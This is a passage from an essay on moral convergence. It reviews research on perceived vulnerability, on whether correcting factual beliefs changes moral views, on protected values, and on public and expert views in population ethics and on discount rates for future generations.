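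The ratings may also include some of the moral judgment they are supposed to explain. To *mistreat* someone is to treat them wrongly, so a person who thinks officials treat illegal immigrants as they deserve has a reason to rate them as less vulnerable to mistreatment, even if she knows exactly what happens to them. The ratings were also related to measures of people's values. People who saw the environment as vulnerable had more moral concern for plants and animals, and people who saw the powerful as vulnerable scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. Womick and colleagues expected these relationships, but they make it harder to treat the ratings as simple factual beliefs.

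### Does perceived harm cause condemnation?

Moral foundations theorists can argue that people first condemn an act and then see harm in it. Someone disgusted by an act, for example, may assume that it must hurt somebody. In that case, a strong correlation between perceived harm and condemnation would not be evidence that moral judgment is based on harm. Haidt's view that people make up reasons for their judgments after the fact predicts the same correlation.

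Dyadic theorists already accept that condemnation can lead people to perceive victims, so the dispute is about whether perceived harm also causes condemnation, and how much. An experiment can settle this in a way that surveys taken at a single moment can't. Womick and colleagues asked 506 people to read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless man. Some then wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm, others about how the homeless man might be, and a control group only read the story. Those who wrote about the executive judged his refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless man judged it more harshly.

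This is good evidence that thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a moral judgment. It doesn't show that vulnerability is the only cause, or that differences in vulnerability produced the existing divide between liberals and conservatives. Writing about a person's troubles may also make participants like him more, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. A story about two strangers is unlikely to engage loyalty or purity much, so moral foundations theory could easily accommodate the result.

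Another objection is that a concept of harm broad enough to cover everything people condemn explains very little. If "harm" includes a broken arm, an insult to the flag and an offence against God, then saying that everyone cares about harm is close to saying that everyone condemns what they think is bad. The differences once described in terms of the purity foundation are now described as differences in how vulnerable people think the Divine is, which may be mostly a change of vocabulary.

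The objection is strong against the claim that liberals and conservatives share the same values, but weaker against the research as a whole. Measuring vulnerability produced specific predictions about donations and about the executive that could have turned out false, and moral foundations theory doesn't obviously predict either result. The finding that conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly distributed than liberals do is also new and interesting, whatever we call it.

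Political research on both theories has mostly tested Americans. The participants in Womick and colleagues' studies were also predominantly white, which matters because race and politics are closely connected in the United States. People in countries with a different history might not divide over police officers and immigrants in the same way. The four clusters also leave out many possible victims, including fetuses, which conservatives saw as especially vulnerable in early tests.

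### Which disagreements about harm are factual?

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, who co-wrote the paper, told Manne that political disagreement comes from different assumptions about vulnerability rather than from fundamentally different values. Some of these assumptions are not beliefs about non-moral facts, so even if she is right, it doesn't follow that most political disagreement is derivative, or that people would agree if they knew who was really being harmed.

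How often people assault immigrants or police officers is a factual question, even if the records are poor. Whether anything can wrong a forest is a different kind of question. A botanist can say how many trees will die and how long others will take to grow back, and two people who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the forest matters apart from the people and animals who use it. They disagree about its *moral status*, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Most disputes about vulnerability have both parts:

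| Target | Questions that facts could settle | Questions they could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | How often people attack or cheat them, and whether the law protects them | Whether a country owes them as much as it owes its citizens |
| Police officers | How dangerous their work is compared with other jobs | Whether a risk that someone accepts for pay matters as much as one forced on them |
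| A forest | How much damage logging does, and which people and animals it affects | Whether the forest matters for its own sake |
| A fetus | When it becomes able to feel pain | Whether ending its life wrongs it, even before then |
| God | Whether God exists and cares what people do | Whether people should punish each other for offending God |

Better information could change people's answers even to some of the questions in the last column. For example, learning that an animal feels pain may lead someone to care about it, though it may not. In Womick and colleagues' early tests, people who saw a target as highly vulnerable also gave it higher moral status. This correlation could mean that they thought the target mattered because it could suffer, or that they thought anything so important must be easy to wrong.

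*Vulnerability as a normative concept* explains the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that we should protect the interests of people who are especially vulnerable to our actions. We should do so because our choices affect them more, not because their interests count for more than other people's. On this account, being vulnerable seems to be a descriptive matter, and a separate moral principle makes it important. Someone who rejects that principle can therefore agree about who is vulnerable and still deny having a duty to help. Even people who accept the principle have to decide which things have interests, and many would say that a flag has none.

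Religious disagreements are harder to classify. If two people would agree about blasphemy once they agreed about God, their disagreement about blasphemy is derivative by definition. But no crime survey or medical study can settle whether God exists, and philosophers who know the arguments still disagree. The dispute about blasphemy might disappear under idealised reflection with full information, yet in practice last as long as any clash of basic values. WAM-convergence requires that people with power actually reach accurate views, so a factual disagreement nobody can resolve may be just as much of an obstacle to it.

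Two people who agreed completely about who or what is vulnerable to harm could still disagree about what to do, as Ruth and Daniel do about euthanasia when they accept the same forecast. So even if everyone judges morality by perceived harm, it doesn't follow that moral disagreement is just disagreement about vulnerability.

Even if liberals and conservatives have separate moral foundations, that wouldn't make their disagreement fundamental. Someone may score high on authority because he thinks disobedient children grow up to be unhappy, and he might score lower if he learned that they don't. The questionnaire measures how much weight people give a concern, but not what they think would happen if everyone ignored it. The psychologists' dispute is about how the mind produces moral judgments, and either theory could be right whether or not better-informed people would agree on moral questions.

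Goya-Tocchetto suggests that people could reduce political conflict by talking about vulnerability directly rather than trying to change each other's values. The experiment with the executive gives this some support, but writing about vulnerability moved judgments in both directions, depending on whose vulnerability people wrote about. If one accurate campaign described assaults on immigrants and another described assaults on police officers, and each reached only people already inclined to sympathise, the two sides would disagree more despite being better informed.

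## Whether correcting factual beliefs removes moral disagreement

If a moral disagreement derives from a factual one, it should shrink once both sides accept the same facts. Researchers can test this by asking people to imagine that a fact is different, or by giving them real evidence, and seeing whether their moral views change. Studies that use real evidence need to measure both factual beliefs and moral views, because people whose moral views stay the same may have either rejected the evidence or accepted it.

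### Imagining that the facts are different

The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, varied the factual beliefs behind a moral question, which she called *informational assumptions*, and asked people whether their judgment would change. Daniel, for example, opposes legalising euthanasia because he expects many elderly patients to feel pressure to die. An interviewer using Wainryb's method would ask him to suppose that the safeguards work and almost nobody feels pressure. If he says he would then support legalisation, his opposition depends on his forecast. If Ruth would also change sides after accepting his forecast, their disagreement is derivative.

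Changing the fact while leaving the person's values alone is the most direct test of derivative disagreement. A survey might show that opponents of euthanasia expect more pressure on patients than supporters do, but not whether that expectation is why they oppose it. Rottman and Young (2014), in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, cite Wainryb's study among the evidence that children use their factual beliefs to work out what social events mean.

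Even young children seem to understand that people with different information can see the same act differently. Wainryb and Ford (1998), in *Young Children's Evaluations of Acts Based on Beliefs Different from Their Own*, interviewed 60 children aged 3, 5 and 7 about characters who did something potentially harmful or unfair because of factual or moral beliefs the children didn't share. Children of all three ages took the characters' factual beliefs into account, but making allowances for someone else's mistake is easier than giving up one's own view.

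Imagining that the facts are different is a weak substitute for learning that they are. People may not be good at predicting how they would respond to new evidence. Daniel may say that evidence would change his mind because he wants to sound reasonable, and then find fault with every study that reports good results. He may also keep picturing frightened patients while trying to suppose there are none. And if he actually changed his mind, he might lose friends who campaign alongside him, which he doesn't risk by answering a hypothetical question.

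The imagined version has the advantage that nobody has to trust the source. Idealised reflection includes full information, so what people would think if they accepted the facts matters more for convergence than what they think after reading a report they don't believe.

### People who say the facts wouldn't matter

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, who indicated that their view of the death penalty would stay the same if they turned out to be wrong about whether executions deter crime. Of these residents, 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most knew little about the relevant facts.

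This disagreement about the death penalty may not be as fundamental as it looks. Ellsworth and Ross noticed that people tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. They suggest that a person's view may be an emotional reflection of how she sees herself politically, rather than a conclusion she reached from reasons. If so, the fact that she would keep her view doesn't show that it expresses a basic value. She might give it up if she reflected on why she holds it.

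Later polls suggest that these people predicted their own behaviour fairly well. The University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995) describes a study by Ellsworth and her colleague Samuel Gross of how American opinion changed over 35 years. Support rose from 47% in 1966 to nearly three quarters, while belief in deterrence fell. Retribution was by far the most common reason supporters gave.

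If most supporters had favoured executions because they believed executions prevented murders, support should have fallen as that belief declined. But poll averages can't show whether the people who stopped believing in deterrence were supporters of the death penalty, and other influences could have increased support. Supporters may also have turned to retribution as a justification because deterrence had become harder to defend.

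### Giving people real information

Suppose that opponents of immigration think 30% of their country's population was born abroad, supporters think 20%, and the true figure is 15%. Researchers tell both groups the true figure, and everyone believes it. The share who want less immigration stays at 70% among opponents and 30% among supporters. In this invented case, the correction has removed the factual disagreement but not the political one.

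It wouldn't follow that the two groups have different basic values. The opponents may care less about the number of immigrants than about wages or crime, which the researchers told them nothing about. Information about immigrants' circumstances could also improve people's opinion of immigrants without changing the policy they want, since someone can think well of her foreign neighbours and still want the country to admit fewer people. Researchers who ask only about opinions of immigrants, or only about policy, could easily overstate or understate what a correction achieved.

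Evidence can also fail to resolve disagreement because people judge it by its conclusion. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, discuss a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting evidence about deterrence. Each side found the research that supported its view more convincing, and people reported that their views had become more extreme. These self-reports are less reliable than a comparison of participants' answers before and after. Because the evidence conflicted, the experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to a clear answer.

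In a doctoral dissertation, *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, Rampy (2015) tested whether liberals and conservatives would judge differently if their assumptions about the setting changed. In one study, they rated how relevant various concerns were to morality while imagining that they lived in the United States, Iran or no particular country. In another, they read about a minority whose rights were violated by the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country called Kasbara. Neither liberals' nor conservatives' judgments differed significantly between the versions. Rampy takes this to support the *intuitionist* view that people judge automatically and find factual reasons afterwards.

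The results could have other explanations. A person who thinks that no government may violate a minority's rights should give the same answer about Iran and the United States, however carefully she has reasoned. Naming a different country is also an indirect way to change someone's assumptions, since she learns nothing specific about what would happen to the minority or why the government acted.

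In everyday life, people often revise a moral judgment after learning new details about the behaviour they judged (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022), as those who wrote about the wealthy executive's vulnerability did. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* reports that people adjusted their ratings of others' behaviour after learning about the context, although some may have doubted that the people they were judging were real. It is probably easier to change one's mind about a stranger than about the death penalty, because more people have argued about the death penalty for years or chosen a political party partly because of it.

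### When moral views shape factual beliefs

Corrections would also have little effect if people's moral views produced their factual beliefs. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people how immoral they thought certain acts were regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected. The more immoral people thought an act was, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This was true of both artificial dilemmas and real issues such as capital punishment. The studies ranged from versions of the trolley problem to evidence about stem cell research, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*.

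People who condemn an act also tend to expect it to do harm, which could mean that they condemn it because of the expected harm. To test whether moral views also influence factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto had people read essays on whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays gave no information about its costs and benefits, but people's beliefs about them changed anyway. So moral views can influence factual beliefs, although factual beliefs may influence moral views too.

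People tend to adopt factual beliefs that fit their moral judgments, which makes those judgments easier to make. Someone who thinks executions are wrong but save many innocent lives faces a painful choice. If she comes to believe that executions deter nobody, she no longer has to choose. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, argues that this tendency worsens political conflict, because groups with different values end up with different factual beliefs as well. *What Is Right Is Right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, adds that social reinforcement helps keep such beliefs in place.

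Moral discomfort can make people find research less plausible. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* reports an experiment in the Netherlands and Germany in which participants read six short accounts of alleged scientific studies. Three supported morally offensive conclusions, such as a link between a virus and homosexuality, and three supported neutral ones. Participants rated the offensive studies 0.28 standard deviations less plausible than the neutral ones. The difference is small, and an offensive claim may sometimes deserve more suspicion because people have used similar false claims to do harm.

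People don't always regard this influence as a mistake. Across three studies, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent. This complicates the appeal to idealised reflection, which is supposed to remove errors. A person who thinks she morally ought to believe her friend is innocent may resist a procedure that makes her follow the evidence alone, and may not accept its result as her own considered view.

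A factual dispute that accompanies a moral one is poor evidence that the moral one stems from it. Two people who disagree about the death penalty may disagree about whether it deters crime only because each has adopted the belief that suits their side. If one of them has to give up that belief, they can look for another that supports the same position.

### Protected values

Some people say that no benefit could justify certain acts. Psychologists call the values behind these judgments *protected values*. Someone with a protected value for old forests would oppose clearing one however much good it did, so correcting her beliefs about the benefits should not change her mind. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than concern about consequences.

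*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on whether people mean it when they call an act unacceptable whatever its benefits. In the first, an interviewer asked 50 students about 13 acts, including buying clothes made by young children and cutting down an old forest. On average, students said that 57% of the acts were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each of these acts acceptable. They thought of one about half the time, but withdrew only about 10% of their absolute refusals.

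In a later experiment, some participants had to think of benefits that might justify half of the acts on a list. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those acts but hardly changed for the others (46% and 47%). So people didn't apply the lesson to acts they hadn't been asked to think about. In another experiment, which offered more ways to qualify an answer, the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%, which could easily be due to chance.

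Small risks softened people's refusals more. Participants imagined being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, with information from the most objective source they could imagine. Some said that a particular harm was unacceptable however unlikely it was, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without that harm. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

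| Chance of harm | People expressing a protected value | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If no benefit could outweigh a harm, even a tiny chance of it should be unacceptable. But many people who expressed such a "protected value" accepted a tiny chance of the harm. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that these people may have treated one in ten million as zero. In another experiment, however, people with protected values also responded to the amount of harm.

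People also found it hard to believe that two protected values could conflict. Participants acting as president of the United States had to choose which of two programs to cut, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programs involved protected values, participants said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither program did. Yet in about two thirds of the cases involving protected values, they didn't think it immoral to sacrifice one for the other.

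Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". This somewhat overstates their results, since most absolute refusals remained after participants were asked for counterexamples. The participants were mostly students or people who had found the study online, and each experiment had only about 50. Some may have changed their answers because the instructions implied that they should.

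The challenges also pushed people only toward accepting trade-offs. Horne and colleagues used a counterexample to push people the other way. Their participants endorsed a utilitarian principle and then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it wrong to act for the best overall result. Afterwards they believed in the principle less, and the change lasted several hours. Counterexamples can evidently weaken both absolute prohibitions and the principle that consequences should decide, so a person's conclusions may depend on which counterexamples she meets.

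Giving up an absolute rule doesn't bring agreement by itself. Suppose one person admits that she would let a company clear an old forest if this led to a cure for cancer, while another would allow it for a new motorway. Neither now has a protected value, but they disagree as much as before about clearing the forest for a motorway. Still, facts about the benefits can now matter to both of them. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron is more hopeful about what he calls *moralistic* goals, which people try to impose on others regardless of what is truly in the others' interests. He thinks these goals often come with values based on false beliefs, so reflection can weaken them.

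### What a failed correction shows

Correcting a factual belief can fail to change people's moral views because they have different basic values, because they don't trust the source of the correction, or because the fact mattered little to them. Measuring the factual belief as well as the moral view helps distinguish these causes.

| Factual belief | Moral view | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
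| Stays the same | Stays the same | People distrust the source, or their moral view makes the evidence seem weak |
| Changes | Stays the same | The fact mattered little to them, or they have different basic values |
| Changes | Stays the same, with a new factual reason | They were looking for facts to support a view they already held |
| Changes | Moves toward the other side's | The disagreement was at least partly derivative |

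If people never accept the correction, the experiment provides almost no evidence about their values. Distrust could still sustain their moral disagreement in practice, especially if each side trusts only sources that share its moral views.

When a moral disagreement survives a factual correction, it is harder to tell whether the two sides differ in basic values or the correction addressed the wrong fact. A supporter of the death penalty who learns that executions deter nobody may keep her view because she thinks murderers deserve to die, but she might abandon it on learning how often courts convict innocent people. To show that her disagreement with an opponent is fundamental, researchers would need an argument by elimination like Brandt's about the Hopi, in which they corrected each factual belief that might matter to either of them. The death penalty studies here don't come close to that,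 since they mostly concern deterrence, which isn't the reason supporters most often give.

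## Public and expert views on future generations and population ethics

*Population ethics* is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Most people have heard arguments about the death penalty for years, but few have a settled view on whether the future should contain ten billion very happy people or a thousand times as many whose lives are barely worth living. The subject is young even among philosophers, and Derek Parfit set out many of its central problems only in 1984.

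Population ethics is a harder test of convergence than familiar moral questions because the people affected can't object. Enslaved people could resist and workers could strike, but people who don't exist yet can do neither. If we decide not to create them, they will never exist to complain, and if we create them with miserable lives, they can complain only after the decision is made. People today therefore have to find their own mistakes, mostly by thinking about imaginary cases. If the future brings many unfamiliar moral questions, population ethics may be a better guide to it than abortion or capital punishment.

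### Comparing two worlds

Suppose World A has 10 billion people at a welfare level of 80, and World Z has 10 trillion people at a level of 1. A life is worth living if its welfare is above 0, so every life in both worlds is worth living, though only barely in World Z. The *total view* ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the *average view* ranks them by welfare per person. A *critical-level view* subtracts a threshold, here 2, from each person's welfare before adding it up.

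| View | World A | World Z | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion | 10,000 billion × 1 = 10,000 billion | Z |
| Average | 80 | 1 | A |
| Critical level of 2 | 10 billion × 78 = 780 billion | 10,000 billion × −1 = −10,000 billion | A |

The total view implies that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

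The other two views avoid this result in World Z but have strange implications of their own. On the average view, we could improve a world of ten people in agony by adding an eleventh whose agony is slightly milder. On the critical-level view, adding one person at −50 lowers the score by 52, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it by 100. It would therefore be better to create one miserable person than 100 people with lives worth living.

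Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem. *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* points out that the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. A deontologist who cares about promises and rights still has to compare A and Z if neither world involves breaking a promise or violating a right.

### Why every theory has an unwelcome implication

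The repugnant conclusion also follows from steps that look harmless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. The first step adds 10 billion people at a welfare level of 40 to World A, without affecting anyone already there. It is hard to see how adding people with good lives could make the world worse. The second step replaces this larger population with 20 billion people who are all at 62, which seems better because the average is higher (62 instead of 60) and there is no inequality. If so, the final world is also better than World A, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in A. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

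Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. She might say that adding people with good lives can make a world worse, or that some populations can't be ranked against each other.

Philosophers have since proved more general results of this kind, called *impossibility theorems*, which show that no theory satisfies every condition that most people find compelling. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius 2009) proves that no theory can meet five such conditions at once. One of them is, roughly, that a population whose members are all equally well off is better than a population of the same size whose members are all worse off than that. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) presents a similar theorem. According to Greaves, in *Population axiology*, there are several such theorems using different sets of conditions, and choosing a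 theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

These theorems make convergence harder to expect. If *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* is right, they appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, but not which one. Two people could start with the same convictions, discover the same contradiction, and resolve it by giving up different beliefs, without either making a mistake in logic.

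Michael Huemer, who argued that societies have converged on liberal values, thinks there is a principled way to choose which intuitions to give up. His paper *In Defence of Repugnance* argues that several biases may distort the intuition against the repugnant conclusion. For example, people can't picture 10,000 billion lives, and they may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. The paper also argues that theories designed to avoid the conclusion have even more counterintuitive results. If everyone agreed about which intuitions were unreliable, they might well agree about which to give up. But a critic can look for distortions behind the other intuitions too, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare the distortions.

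### What the public thinks about adding people

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with Americans, most of whom had no training in population ethics. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

Two experiments tested whether people think it is good to add happy people to the world. Many philosophers find it intuitive that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create new happy people, a view known as the *intuition of neutrality*. Most of them still think it is bad to create someone whose life is full of suffering, and the combination of these two views is called the *asymmetry*.

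In the larger of the two experiments, 369 people imagined adding one person to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad. The new person was either as happy or as unhappy as possible. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference.

| Existing world | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
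|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought adding a happy person was good, and about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. Fewer than 2% said that the question made no sense or that they couldn't answer it. These results count against the claim that neutrality about adding happy people is common sense, although an average above 4, the neutral answer, doesn't show how many participants chose 4.

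People were less enthusiastic about large populations. In another experiment, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size, with plenty of planets and resources. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (an average rating of 5.12), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). Their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. When the civilisations were unhappy, they preferred the smaller one at every size. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 46% of participants thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives.

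Worries about overcrowding probably explain part of this. Some participants mentioned overcrowding even after accepting that the imaginary civilisations didn't have it. To that extent, people who seemed to disagree about the value of a larger population were picturing different populations.

### Weighing happiness against suffering

Caviola and colleagues also asked what percentage of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. In the first version, happy people felt as though they were falling in love and unhappy people as though they were being tortured. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

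Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, which is a belief about experience rather than a moral view. A later version therefore described mild feelings of equal intensity. Participants learned that an hour of one followed by an hour of the other would seem neutral overall to anyone who went through both. The average answer fell to 62%, and the most common was 51%.

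Thirty-seven percent of people answered 50% or 51%, compared with 20% in an earlier experiment that also described mild feelings but didn't specify that they were equally intense. So the clarification probably removed some disagreement, as it should if that disagreement was derivative. But most people still required a clear majority to be happy, while a large minority treated happiness and suffering as equally important. That remaining difference is a good candidate for a fundamental disagreement, because everyone had accepted the same description of the feelings.

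Disagreement about population ethics is also only weakly related to political divisions. Liberals required a higher percentage of happy people than conservatives did in the first version, but political orientation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in answers. Resolving the disagreements between left and right would therefore do little to resolve disagreement about population ethics.

### What changed when people reflected

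Caviola and colleagues studied how people trade off average against total welfare by asking 461 people to compare a small civilisation of 1,000 people at level 100 with larger ones at lower levels. They told some participants to follow their gut and others to think carefully. The table shows the answers about happy civilisations on a scale from 1 (definitely prefer the small civilisation) to 7 (definitely prefer the large one). The spread is the standard deviation of the answers.

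| Large civilisation | Average, gut reaction | Average, reflection | Spread, gut reaction | Spread, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 1.93 | 2.15 |

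Those who reflected gave answers closer to the total view in every row. Caviola and colleagues cautiously suggest that many people might support a broadly total view after careful thought. But those who reflected still preferred 1,000 people at level 100 to a billion at level 50, although the billion would have 500,000 times as much total happiness.

Reflection also didn't increase agreement. In four of the five comparisons, people who reflected gave more spread-out answers, and the same was true for unhappy civilisations. The differences are small and could be partly due to chance. Answers also have more room to vary when their average moves from one end of a scale toward the middle. Still, if a little reflection tended to produce agreement here, the spread should have shrunk.

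Some of the change may have come from better arithmetic. In a separate experiment, participants compared a civilisation of 4,000 people at happiness level 60 with one of 6,000 people at level 40. Only 47% recognised that the total happiness was the same. Careful thought could correct this mistake without changing anyone's values. But participants who made no such mistakes also preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, so poor arithmetic can't be the main reason people care about averages.

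Many participants contradicted themselves. In Caviola and colleagues' final experiment, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000. The larger world has a better average only because it adds 1,000 people who are suffering terribly. Yet when asked the general question, participants said on average that adding such people was bad. Of those asked about unhappy populations, 35% sided with the total view on the general question but with the average view on the specific cases.

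Such people don't have a stable view for others to disagree with, so the experiments can't show what view they would eventually reach. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper, called it a strong start but wanted further studies before drawing confident conclusions about the public's views. Participants also found the material difficult. In the reflection experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded about a quarter of them for misunderstanding the zero point on the happiness scale, although the results showed the same pattern with them included.

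### What 29 experts agreed on

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* is a 2021 joint statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that researchers should give weight to a theory's other properties. The group includes Hilary Greaves, who wrote *Population axiology*, and William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*.

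The statement's signatories agree about how to judge theories, but not about which theory is true or whether World Z is better than World A. Some accept the repugnant conclusion. Others think the idea of a life barely worth living may be too unclear for the conclusion to mean anything, or that the enormous populations it describes could never exist and so don't matter in practice. Two signatories may therefore agree about almost nothing else in population ethics. In the short term, the statement could even widen the debate, because it brings back theories that other researchers had ruled out.

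The statement's 29 signatures also give little idea of what share of experts would sign it. In an online discussion, one critic asked how anyone could know that there weren't 30 equally prominent people who thought the repugnant conclusion very important. Spears (2021), one of the 29, replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that researchers in many fields publish joint statements. That is a fair defence of publishing it, but it doesn't answer the critic's question.

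Late in life, Parfit changed his mind about part of this. He called his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that we can't reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. Zuber and colleagues note that he might still never have accepted their three claims.

Theories that disagree about World Z, Parfit's imagined world of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, might still recommend the same thing in every realistic choice. If so, people could agree in practice without resolving the theoretical dispute. This is more plausible for the choices governments face now than for a future in which people could create enormous populations of digital minds.

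### How much experts would discount the future

Governments have to decide how much to spend on benefits that will come decades from now. Economists compare these benefits with present costs using a *social discount rate*, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year until it arrives. At a rate of 2%, a benefit worth £1 million in 100 years is valued at about £138,000 today.

One reason to discount future benefits is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. Economists call this the *wealth effect*. Another reason is *pure time preference*, which means giving people's welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Someone who discounts only because of the wealth effect may still think future people matter as much as we do.

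Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts to find out where they disagreed about discount rates. According to an earlier version of the paper, the experts recommended rates from 0 to 10%, with an average of 2.27%. More than three quarters found the median rate of 2% acceptable. An expert can find 2% acceptable while thinking another rate better, so the experts agreed more on a tolerable policy than on the right answer.

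The experts were further apart on pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%, according to the paper's figures as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). Small differences between these rates have larger effects over time. At 0.5% a year, welfare in 100 years counts for 61% as much as welfare today, and at 1.1% it counts for 33%. After 500 years, the figures are 8% and 0.4%. Experts who could easily compromise on a new railway might therefore disagree greatly about the distant future.

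In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) put similar questions to philosophers, who as a group strongly supported a discount rate of 2%. When the researchers entered both groups' views on what should determine the rate into a climate-economy model, they found support in both groups for policies in line with UN climate targets. But the philosophers differed from economists about how ethics should enter the calculation. One respondent, for example, stressed that it is acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people close to us.

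The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* draws on a sample of 29 philosophers, all with expertise in discounting. Philosophers who object to discounting as a method are probably less likely to become experts in it, so the sample may overstate how much philosophers in general agree with economists.

The *simple Ramsey rule* shows how people can agree on a discount rate while disagreeing about ethics. It sets the rate at *δ* + *ηg*, where *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The rule is only an illustration here, because Drupp and colleagues found that most experts don't follow it when they recommend a rate.

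Suppose that Anna and Ben both expect growth of 1% a year. Anna sets pure time preference (*δ*) at zero and *η* at 2, while Ben sets *δ* at 1% and *η* at 1. Both arrive at a discount rate of 2%. If both then learn that growth will stop, their rates diverge, with Anna's falling to zero and Ben's to 1%. Anna now values a benefit of £1 million in 100 years at £1 million, and Ben values it at about £370,000.

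Ben Groom worked on both surveys. In the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*, he says that agreement on policy outcomes builds expert consensus and would help build support for new US guidance on discounting. He also thinks that philosophers' perspectives complement economists' by providing ethical checks on climate models, and that policymakers will overlook these insights if economists continue to dominate the debate. A shared discount rate doesn't answer the ethical question of how many people should exist, so it leaves open the choice between World A and World Z.

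### Concern for future people when it has a cost

Participants in the population experiments did not have to give anything up to say that happy people make the world better, so their answers are only weak evidence of how much priority they would give future people.

Imagining that they had to act seems to have made participants more cautious. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted a higher ratio of happy to unhappy people when asked whether they would push a button to create a population than when asked only to judge its value. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives the average as about 100 to 1 for pushing the button and roughly 3 to 1 for the value judgment. The Center is an advocacy group. A few extreme answers can also greatly raise an average ratio, and Caviola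 and colleagues say that differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

A public survey that asks only whether future generations matter measures stated concern but not how much priority people give them. Suppose 80% of people say that future generations matter as much as people alive today, but only 30% would accept a tax of £500 a year to protect them. The second figure is closer to a measure of priority.

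Even the second figure would be hard to interpret. Some of those who refused the tax might not care much about future people after all. Others might be unable to afford the tax, or doubt that the government would spend the money well. Others might expect people in 2126 to be much richer than themselves, and think it unfair for the poor to pay for the rich. This last group would be applying the economists' wealth effect, and might support the tax if they learned that future people would be poorer.

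## Public and expert views on digital minds

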